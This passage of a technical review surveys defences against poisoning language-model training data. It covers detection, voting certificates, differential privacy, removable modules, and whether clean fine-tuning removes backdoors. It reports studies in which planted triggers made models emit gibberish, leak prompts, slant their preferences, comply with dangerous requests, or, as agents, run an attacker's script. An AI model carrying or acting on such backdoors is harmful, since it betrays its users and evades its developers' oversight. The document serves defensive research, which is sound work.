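| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Every feature that matters appears in many clean examples | Some useful features are rare |

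They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the pictures, or a fifth in one test with more poison. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% in all eight tests, from as low as 11% without a defence.

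This method needed no vetted set, but training 100,000 language models is infeasible. The assumption is also doubtful for web text, which has many strong benign features. For example, a licence notice continues the same way on thousands of pages.

A vetted set might supply a better assumption, that honest features appear in vetted data and triggers do not. But suppose a small harbour office has 250 web pages, each containing an unusual station code followed by long rows of tide measurements. These pages resemble Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. If the vetted set contains no tide tables, the assumption fails for these honest pages.

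The first method would keep both the harbour's pages and 250 poisoned pages, because neither would affect results for the vetted set. A model of normal data would probably reject both, since neither resembles its training data. Both might also have unusual loss curves. A developer could make any of these detectors stricter or more lenient, but could not tell from the vetted set who wrote the pages. If an attacker had published exactly the same 250 pages as the harbour, neither the vetted set nor the unchecked set would be any different, so any detector that used only those sets would have to give the same result.

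A larger vetted set helps if it is a random sample of honest web text, because a feature's absence from the set is then evidence against the pages that contain it. As with an audit, the sample needs about 3N/k pages to have a 95% chance of including a given feature, where N is the number of pages in the corpus and k is the number that share the feature. In a corpus of a billion pages, that is about 12 million pages for the harbour's 250 pages and 1.2 million for a feature on 2,500 pages.

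Someone also has to check the sample. A random sample of 12 million pages would include about three of the attacker's 250, and if nobody recognised them, the trigger would look as harmless as the tide tables. Checking at a minute per page would take one person about a hundred years. The web also has so many rare features that even a 5% chance that the sample misses each one would leave many honest pages under suspicion.

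A vetted set chosen for its known origins would be easier to assemble, but it systematically underrepresents some kinds of text. The Common Pile has few hobby pages and almost nothing in languages other than English, so finding a feature in web data but not in the Common Pile would be weak evidence of poison.

Detection can still help people choose which pages to check. If a detector grouped suspicious pages by the feature they shared, a reviewer could look at a few pages from each group and ask the harbour office whether it had published them. The answer would come from outside both datasets. This would be practical for hundreds of groups, but probably not for millions.

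### A theorem on detection

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective attack is always detectable, in a certain sense, if the defender has clean data to compare with the suspect data. Because of this assumption, the result does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues.

The test trains one model on the reference data and another on the suspect data. For a given input, it finds the plausible labels under each model. A label is plausible if the input, with that label, is not among the most unusual fraction ε of examples. The test flags the input if the two models have no plausible label in common. In one illustration, an attacker adds magenta squares to training pictures and labels them "airliner". For a picture of a military jet with such a square, the only plausible label might be "military jet" under the reference model and "airliner" under the suspect model, so the test would flag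 the picture.

Under the theorem's assumptions, if the two datasets are independent and nobody has tampered with either, the models share a plausible label with probability at least (1 − ε)². For ε = 0.05 this is about 90%, so the models disagree by chance, sharing no plausible label, at most 10% of the time. An attack counts as effective on an input only if it makes the suspect model accept the attacker's label and no other, while the reference model rejects that label. Such an attack always produces a disagreement, so much of the guarantee comes from this definition. The guarantee may not cover an attack that only makes the wrong answer more likely.

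In experiments with planted patches, the test flagged between 0% and 1.6% of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, it missed at most 2.4% of poisoned pictures when at least 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, but about 48% when only 0.002% was. At that lower rate, the patch still worked 69% of the time. Some of the missed pictures must be ones on which the patch had no effect. Even so, poisoning rates on the web are likely to be closer to 0.002% than to 0.1%, or lower still.

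The theorem covers classification with a fixed list of labels, where attackers alter existing examples. Esfandiari and colleagues leave attacks that add new examples for future work, although a stranger on the web would normally attack by adding documents. They also say they know of no lower bound on the amount of clean data required. The estimate of 12 million pages applies to only one way of using a vetted set, so it is not a lower bound either.

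The experiments used the entire clean training set as the reference, so they do not show how small the reference could be. A developer who had a clean copy of all the training data could just train on it. The test would be more useful for checking whether someone has altered a dataset that was once clean. A web corpus that nobody has ever checked has no earlier copy known to be clean.

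## Limiting what any unchecked document can do

A developer who cannot tell poisoned documents from honest ones may still be able to limit how much each unchecked document affects the model, because the limit applies to all of them equally. The developer can set this limit by combining the votes of many models or by adding noise during training. A looser approach confines the unchecked data to a part of the model that the developer can switch off.

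### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote on every prediction. A hash of each example's content determines its part, so an attacker who adds an example cannot move any of the others. Training is deterministic, so the same part always produces the same classifier. An added example therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote on each prediction.

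The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. At worst, each poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. The winner stays ahead as long as

2 × number of poisoned examples < n₁ − n₂

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, 199 poisoned documents could change at most 199 votes, and the original answer would still win 501 to 499. A 200th could produce a tie, and the answer would then change only if the fixed tie-breaking rule favored the other one. An attacker who alters an existing document instead of adding one may affect two votes, because the altered document can move to a different part of the data, which changes both the part it leaves and the part it joins.

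The certificate also covers backdoors, even if the developer does not know the trigger. Suppose the models vote 700 to 300 on a message containing a trigger. If the attacker planted fewer than 200 documents, models trained without those documents would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this defeats a backdoor if the trigger would not also fool models trained on clean data. The certificate applies only to that message, so the developer has to compute a new one for every answer.

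Even a unanimous vote among k models cannot certify an answer against more than k/2 poisoned documents. Protecting against 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take at least 500 models that all agree, or about 1,250 that split 70 to 30. But with more models, each one trains on less data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of poisoned examples at which half of the test images still have a certified correct answer.

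| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

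Digits are so simple that voting works even when each classifier has seen only 20 of them. On the photographs, dividing the data further made the certificates smaller, because the classifiers became too weak to agree. Wang and Feizi found an even steeper decline on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million pictures in a thousand classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. Even 16 models can certify against at most eight poisoned pictures. They suggest estimating the number of parts a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

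Voting can work better in practice than the certificate guarantees, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to change a model's vote. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 pictures with a large black patch, the backdoor worked 70.3% of the time on a single model but 22.5% of the time on the vote of 16 models. With 128 such pictures, though, it worked 83.5% of the time on the vote. If each of 1,000 language models needed about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, an attacker would need well over 100,000 documents to control a majority. No theorem supports that estimate, and a small model trained on little text might need fewer.

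Later work has refined the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents Finite Aggregation, which gets stronger certificates by letting each example contribute to several classifiers with overlapping data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates an ensemble's worst case from the internals of its networks, but only for attacks that change labels.

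A developer could also assign whole websites, rather than single documents, to parts. The certificate would then be stated in terms of the number of poisoned websites, and an attacker who filled one site with thousands of pages would still affect only one vote. This would help little against an attacker who scattered comments across many sites.

### Certificates for generated text

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and each token influences the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore had the models vote on each token before any model continued to the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

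A guarantee that a particular harmful text will not appear can be much stronger than a guarantee that the generated text will not change at all. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and 45 choose "I", 43 choose "You" and 12 choose "Sure". Two poisoned examples could make "You" win by each switching one vote from "I", which might be harmless. To make "Sure" win, an attacker would have to switch 22 votes, 12 from "I" and 10 from "You", for a result of 34 to 33 to 33.

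Ghitu and Wicker got their best results on the narrow task of choosing which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. The copies then voted on each answer. For the median test case, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of 250. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this fine-tuning, but an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation.

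The certificates were much weaker for ordinary prose, where models can express the same idea in many ways. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models, each fine-tuned on a twentieth of a dataset of human preferences between replies. With simple voting, they could certify about the first six tokens of a reply against one poisoned example, but no more than half a token on average against nine examples. When they asked only whether the models could be made to produce a specific unsafe reply, they could certify 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 tokens against nine examples.

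These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote began as a copy of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could change all the votes.

### Giving every model the vetted set

That weakness suggests a use for vetted data. A developer could split only the unchecked set and give each model all of the vetted set:

model i = result of training on the vetted set + part i of the unchecked set

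The certificate is the same as before for poison in the unchecked set, because each document there still affects only one model. But a poisoned document in the vetted set affects every model and invalidates the certificate, so the first premise, that the vetted set contains no poison, has to hold exactly.

Adding the vetted set to each model's training data makes the models more accurate, so they agree more often and the developer can split the unchecked data into more parts. Suppose there are 10 trillion unchecked tokens, 1 trillion vetted tokens and 1,000 models. Each model's share of the unchecked data is 10 billion tokens, enough to train about 500 million parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Adding the vetted set gives each model 1.01 trillion tokens.

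One drawback is that each model sees only 1% more text than a model trained on the vetted set alone, and the vote can use only what many of the models have learned. A fact that appears in 40 unchecked documents reaches at most 40 of the 1,000 models, which will normally be outvoted unless the vetted set also contains the fact. As the number of parts grows, the vote becomes more like a model trained on vetted data alone. The method suits knowledge that is common on the web but scarce in vetted sources, such as the everyday situations on which the Comma models did badly.

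No one appears to have directly tested this arrangement for language models, but two experiments with images tested something similar. Levine and Feizi considered an attacker who can change labels but not pictures, so all the classifiers could share what they learned from the unlabelled pictures and split only the labels. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, compared with 44.5% when the classifiers shared nothing, and half of the test images had certificates against 392 changed labels.

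Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, gave every classifier in a vote the same encoder, a network that turns pictures into useful lists of numbers. On 5,000 labelled pictures, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 97.9% and the average certificate from 2.8 to 68.8 poisoned examples. They assumed that the encoder was clean, but OpenAI had trained it on 400 million captioned images from the public internet. The result shows how much a trustworthy shared encoder would help, but it doesn't show whether a vetted set is large enough to train one.

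### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on every defence that starts from a possibly poisoned dataset. The conjecture is that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a certain prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a set of N, up to a constant factor. It assumes that the attacker knows what clean data looks like and can remove examples as well as add them.

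Informally, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random selection of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot count on finding enough clean examples to learn from.

A more precise argument compares two possible worlds that call for different answers, such as one where a drug is safe and one where it is not. Let δ be the total variation distance between the data from the two worlds, which is roughly the share of the data that differs. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make N examples from one world look exactly like N from the other by changing δN of them on average. As δ shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data, and the attacker needs to change a smaller share of the examples.

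Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three kinds of problem:

- **Memorising unrelated facts.** There are m equally common questions, and the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Learning a given answer takes on the order of m examples, and poisoning about N/m is enough to defeat any defence.
- **Naming known groups.** The learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn what each is called. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker needs about N/k.
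- **Separating round clouds of points.** Each of k classes follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The learner needs on the order of k/Δ examples and the attacker about ΔN/k, where Δ is larger when the input is clearly closer to one class than to the next.

Rarely discussed facts most resemble the memorisation problem. In the earlier example of an uncommon drug with 40 honest pages in a billion, a learner has to read about 25 million random pages to find one of those 40. The formula gives a tolerance on the order of 40 poisoned pages, the same as the number of honest ones. Adding a billion pages about other subjects would not raise that tolerance. An attacker with 250 pages would probably exceed it, whatever defence the developer used.

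If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence for a learner without trusted data. A developer can divide N examples into N/n parts of n examples each, where n is just large enough to train a model that is usually right. The winning answer's lead in votes is then proportional to N/n, and so is the number of poisoned examples that the vote is certified to withstand.

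The remaining way to improve the defence is to reduce n. Wang and colleagues did this by training on altered copies of each picture, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on traffic signs without lowering accuracy. Training on a vetted set could also reduce n, because the models would need fewer unchecked examples. For some questions, vetted data can mean that the conjecture no longer applies, since a developer with two reliable pages about the drug no longer depends on the poisoned ones.

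The conjecture concerns attacks on a single prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may exaggerate the danger to a model's general quality, because the same poisoned examples may not spoil many predictions at once.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but it also limits what a poisoned record can do. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing any one record in the data multiplies the probability of any result, such as the model having a backdoor, by at most e^ε. The probability comes from random noise in training. A smaller ε means a stricter limit.

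During training, the usual method shortens any individual example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length. It then adds the gradients together and adds enough random noise to hide the contribution of any one example.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, work out what this implies for several poisoned items. Changing one item multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, changing a second multiplies it by e^ε again, and so on. For k poisoned items,

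probability of a bad result with poison ≤ e^(kε) × probability without poison

The limit therefore weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned documents. The last column of the table gives the number of poisoned documents at which the guarantee no longer rules out a 100% chance of a bad result, assuming that the chance is one in a million with clean training.

| ε per document | Largest factor, 1 document | Largest factor, 250 documents | Documents until the guarantee is empty |
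|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.9 million | e^4000 | 1 |
| 8 | 2,981 | e^2000 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | e^500 | 7 |
| 0.003 | 1.003 | 2.1 | About 4,600 |

A factor of e^500 has 218 digits, so it limits nothing. To ensure that 250 documents could at most double the probability, a developer would need an ε of ln 2 / 250, or about 0.0028.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model that falls far short of this. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start of pretraining, with an ε of at most 2. At its release, it was the largest such model with openly available parameters.

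VaultGemma's guarantee is also weaker against poison than a reader might expect from its ε. It applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fill at least 410 such sequences, and Google's data mixture could include a document up to seven times. The guarantee also permits a small additional probability, δ, of up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each changed sequence. This term also grows with the number of poisoned sequences. With thirteen, it would exceed 1, and the guarantee would allow even a result that clean training could never produce.

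An attack can still fail when the guarantee is empty. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks on simple private learners did less damage than the theory allows. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) report in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* that protection against backdoors depends on the training settings and the number of poisoned examples. One private method they tested, PATE, worked well because it trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, much like partition voting. However, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a language model memorise other people's secrets, and reports that differential privacy as developers now use it did not stop the attack.

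Vetted data could reduce how much the noise harms the model, because the developer only has to limit the influence of unchecked documents and the training program can use gradients from the vetted set in full. Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with their shared encoder. At an ε of 1, a private classifier built on the encoder was right 95.6% of the time, while the best private classifier they trained from scratch was right 23.7% of the time. The encoder supplied nearly all the knowledge, and the classifier only had to learn ten labels from the private data. Learning new facts from unchecked text would be much harder, because a strict limit on each document also restricts what the model can learn from honest documents about a rare subject.

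### Removable modules

Another approach lets unchecked documents influence only one part of the model, which the developer can switch off for sensitive tasks or after discovering poison.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built such a model to control access to dangerous knowledge. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a language model, next to a larger core, and assigns each module to one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the text, but the training program always updates the module and only sometimes updates the core. This technique is called gradient routing. Switching off the module later removes most of what the model learned about virology in particular.

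In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM had nearly the same effect as leaving the subject out of the training data. The removal was also hard to reverse. A small amount of fine-tuning restored most of what another method had been used to erase from a finished model, but much less of what GRAM had removed.

Roland and colleagues did not test GRAM against data poisoning. A developer could adapt it by training the core on vetted data and a module on unchecked data, but the settings Roland and colleagues used would let unchecked data affect the core. In their main experiment, half of the batches on special subjects also updated the core. The program also switched on a random module during a fifth of the core's own batches, so what that module had learned could affect the core's updates. If the developer set both proportions to zero, the core would be as safe as a model trained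 on vetted data alone, with the same gaps in its knowledge. A poisoned document could still produce a backdoor when the module was switched on, so the developer would have to decide which tasks, such as running commands on a computer, to give to the core alone.

The special subjects made up about 1% of the training data in Roland and colleagues' experiment, whereas unchecked text would make up most of a web corpus, so a small module might not have enough capacity for it.

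One result from Roland and colleagues could help when a developer has identified only some of the poison. They removed the subject labels from half of the training data. Ordinary filtering then left the unlabelled virology papers in the general data, and the filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. They suggest that once a module specialises in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. A module trained on known samples of poison might absorb the effects of undiscovered poison in the same way. But each of their subjects had about 40 million tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as the 250 poisoned documents, and an attacker could make poisoned documents that do not resemble the known samples.

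A simpler design trains the core on vetted data and freezes it before training a small add-on for each unchecked source, so those sources cannot contaminate the core. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons, when used one at a time, worked about as well as GRAM, but interfered with one another when several were active. They also found that DEMix, an earlier method that gives each subject its own expert module without a shared core, did badly when some subjects had little data, because each expert had to learn basic language for itself.

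### Costs for a large language model

The table compares the methods for a developer who wants protection against 250 poisoned documents.

| Method | Training | Each answer | Limit on 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 1,250 models | Each document used by one model | 1,250 models run | Answer cannot change if the lead is more than 500 votes |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | Very large batches, with noise | One model runs | None |
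| Differential privacy, ε ≈ 0.003 | Far more noise | One model runs | Probability of a bad result at most about doubles |
| Removable module | About the same as usual | Slightly larger model runs | Complete with the module off, none with it on |

Training many small models to vote can take less computation than training one large model. If the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3 8B were divided among 1,250 models, each would get about 29 billion, enough for 1.4 billion parameters at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters. Training them all would take less than a fifth of the computation needed to train one 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. Wang and Feizi saw a similar saving with images, where 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train and a single wide one took 5.3.

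The extra computation comes when the models answer questions. For each token of an answer, the 1,250 models would together use 1.8 trillion parameters, about 220 times as many as Qwen3 8B. The answers would also be worse. Kandpal and colleagues' test model, which was about the size of each of these models and trained on a similar amount of web text, did far worse than Qwen3 8B on HellaSwag. Voting might narrow that gap, but it cannot supply facts missing from most of the models' training data. Training all the models on a shared vetted set would help, and the developer could train one model on that set and then make 1,250 copies, instead of repeating the vetted stage 1,250 times.

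Differential privacy greatly increases the compute needed for training but adds none when the model answers. *VaultGemma* reports 100,000 training steps of about 518,000 sequences each, on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. That is 53 trillion tokens for a model an eighth the size of Qwen3 8B. Even with that much training, the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. Protection against 250 documents would require an ε about 700 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

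Removable modules require the least extra computation of these methods. GRAM needed no more training computation than an ordinary model and added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers it modified. Earlier versions of gradient routing were less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original version of gradient routing ended training with about the same loss that a lightly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

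## Whether training on vetted data last removes poison

A developer could also let the model learn from unchecked text without restriction and train it on vetted data at the end. This relies on the fifth premise, that training on clean data erases what the model learned from poison.

Most developers already train in roughly this order, starting with pretraining on the web. Many then add a mid-training stage with a larger share of high-quality text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate good answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Developers of agents often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. These later stages need much less data than pretraining, so a small vetted dataset could be enough for them.

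Models tend to lose behaviours that training no longer reinforces, which is a reason to expect vetted data to overwrite a backdoor. But each training step mainly corrects errors on the text in the current batch, so vetted text without the attacker's trigger does not target the backdoor. If the model gives the right next token a probability of p, the step pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − p. Suppose p is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.05 after the trigger. A vetted example with the trigger pushes with strength 0.95, while one without it pushes with strength 0.1, the same as in a model with no backdoor.

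### Poison that outlasted fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first systematic test of whether later training on clean data removes poison. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Each poisoned model received one of four kinds of poison, which made up 0.1% of its tokens in the main runs. They then gave every model clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

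| Kind of poison | Intended effect | Result after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Prompt extraction | Repeating the prompt, which may be private, after a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Slanted beliefs | Preferring one product, or a false answer, with no trigger | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
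| Jailbreak | Complying with dangerous requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

Three of the four effects therefore persisted, meaning that the fine-tuned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Zhang and colleagues could not easily measure most of the attacks before fine-tuning, because the attacks targeted conversations, which a model cannot hold after pretraining alone. Their results show how much of each effect remained, but not how much the clean data removed.

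In repeats with less poison, the denial-of-service attack still clearly persisted at 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens out of 100 billion. Without the trigger, the models poisoned at 0.1% produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

The jailbreak may have failed because the safety training included dangerous requests with safe answers, the opposite of the behaviour the attacker wanted. The poison may also have taught the models little because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a model that hasn't yet had safety training normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text even without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. The trigger still often made the models' answers incoherent. Hubinger and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had planted theirs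 by fine-tuning. The failed jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that larger models would be safe.

Graf and colleagues found that most of the slant towards an attacker's favoured company disappeared after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. The table gives the average shift in preference, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share remaining |
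|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed more of the slant from larger models, even though larger models learned backdoors better in some studies. When the poison was plain text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", almost none of the slant remained in the two largest models.

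Lower poisoning rates did not consistently leave smaller effects after fine-tuning. In the largest model, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Graf and colleagues tested each pair of companies with only 20 held-out comparisons, so differences this small may be due to chance.

### More clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether longer training on clean text would remove a backdoor. They took poisoned copies of Pythia that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and trained them on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. At 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens. Pythia's original training run had about 80 times as many steps.

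The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every case before the clean training. The attack success rate then fell slowly, by an amount that depended on how often poisoned batches had appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues tried only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

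In a separate run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and followed them with just under 1,000 clean ones. The attack's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so a developer would get most of the benefit early. If such a decline lowered the rate by 20 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,000, the next 20 points would take until step 10,000.

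The clean training also made the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Training on clean text soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked.

Clean fine-tuning did better in one test. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with only harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. None of the harmless examples contained the trigger or a dangerous request, so ordinary training can erase a backdoor without correcting it directly, presumably because it gradually changes parameters that the backdoor depends on.

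### An agent's full training

Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor in an October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which poisoned pretraining data led an agent to run an attacker's script. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 clean examples, almost half of which involved terminal commands or code. Preference training and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks followed.

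The table shows how often the attack succeeded on the 4-billion-parameter model when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, averaged over three runs. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path.

| Stage just completed | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% |
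| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean data made the attack more successful. The pretrained model had not yet learned to answer requests in the agent's format, and once it had, it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could have greatly underestimated the danger.

The attack was weaker in other tests. With a trigger of rare characters, it succeeded on 10.5% of tasks in at least one of 32 attempts, and in 1.8% of single attempts. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in a second way, the success rate for the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The attack never worked with only 250 poisoned documents.

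The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor always produced one fixed command. The study also had no mid-training stage, which is a serious gap for this question because that is where a developer could most easily use billions of tokens of vetted text.

### Why the results differ

Whether the final training removes a backdoor depends partly on whether its trigger appears in the data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of several open models, with a different sequence of three unusual words triggering each backdoor. Twenty steps of training on clean web text left the backdoors intact. In other runs, they inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the texts, or only about 200 of some 20,000, and kept the normal continuation after it. The same number of steps then removed that backdoor.

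Their clean run covered only about 84 million tokens, so it does not contradict the slow decline that Souly and colleagues saw over billions. It does show that the right examples remove poison much more efficiently. But a vetted set is unlikely to contain an attacker's phrase by accident, unless the phrase is ordinary, such as a common file path.

Vetted data that lacks the trigger can still help if it corrects the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a backdoor that switched answers to German, on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%, though not zero. With Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate close to zero. Fine-tuning first on 52,000 general instructions made little difference to that result.

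These examples worked because they made the model likely to answer in German and then trained it not to. The agent's training data, however, contained tens of thousands of ordinary commands, such as requests to list files. These don't lead a backdoored agent to run the attacker's script, so there was no error to correct.

| Clean training after the poison | Contains the trigger | Opposes the behaviour | Amount | Backdoor afterwards |
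|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, Bouger and colleagues | No | No | 84 million tokens | Unchanged |
| General text, Souly and colleagues | No | No | 3.6 billion tokens or more | Slowly weakening |
| Harmless examples, Souly and colleagues | No | No | 100,000 examples | Almost gone |
| Agent training, Hu and colleagues | No | No | 144,000 examples, five times, plus two later stages | Works on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |
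| German questions, English answers, Souly and colleagues | No | Yes | 100 to 2,000 examples | Below 30% to almost gone |
| Web text with the trigger, Bouger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | About 200 texts with the trigger | Gone |

The rows differ in model, backdoor and training method, so they do not give a reliable estimate of how much training it takes to remove a backdoor. But in every row where a small amount was enough, the developer knew either the trigger or the behaviour. A planted false claim is easier to remove, because a vetted set that covers the subject will contradict it even if the developer does not know about the attack.

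The length and learning rate of the last stage matter too. Preference training, which ran for about 220 steps at a peak learning rate one thousandth of that in pretraining, barely changed the agent's backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that poison at the very end of fine-tuning had little effect when the learning rate was close to zero by then. Vetted data placed there would presumably have little effect too. A higher learning rate would let vetted data change the model more, but might also erase useful knowledge learned from the web.

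A backdoor's initial strength and its compatibility with the changes that clean training makes may also help it survive, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

Training on vetted data last also differs from dilution because the vetted data would come after any poisoned data. In the experiments where clean examples strengthened a backdoor, the clean examples were mixed with the poisoned ones.

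### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer can also try to remove backdoors deliberately instead of relying on general training, which is easiest when the trigger is known. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the model's weights, but it assumes the defender can already write prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer worried about unknown web poison cannot do.

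Several groups have therefore tried an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also disables the unknown backdoor.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to weaken an attacker's backdoor by planting a second one and then removing it. The defender used 200 examples to plant the second backdoor and 200 to remove it, along with some examples of refusals. The defender knew that the attacker wanted the model to comply with dangerous requests, but not what the trigger was. The method substantially reduced the success of three types of attack on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Different triggers caused similar changes in the models' middle and later layers, which may explain why removing one backdoor weakened another. The attacker's backdoor came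 from fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones, so the result may not apply to poison from pretraining.

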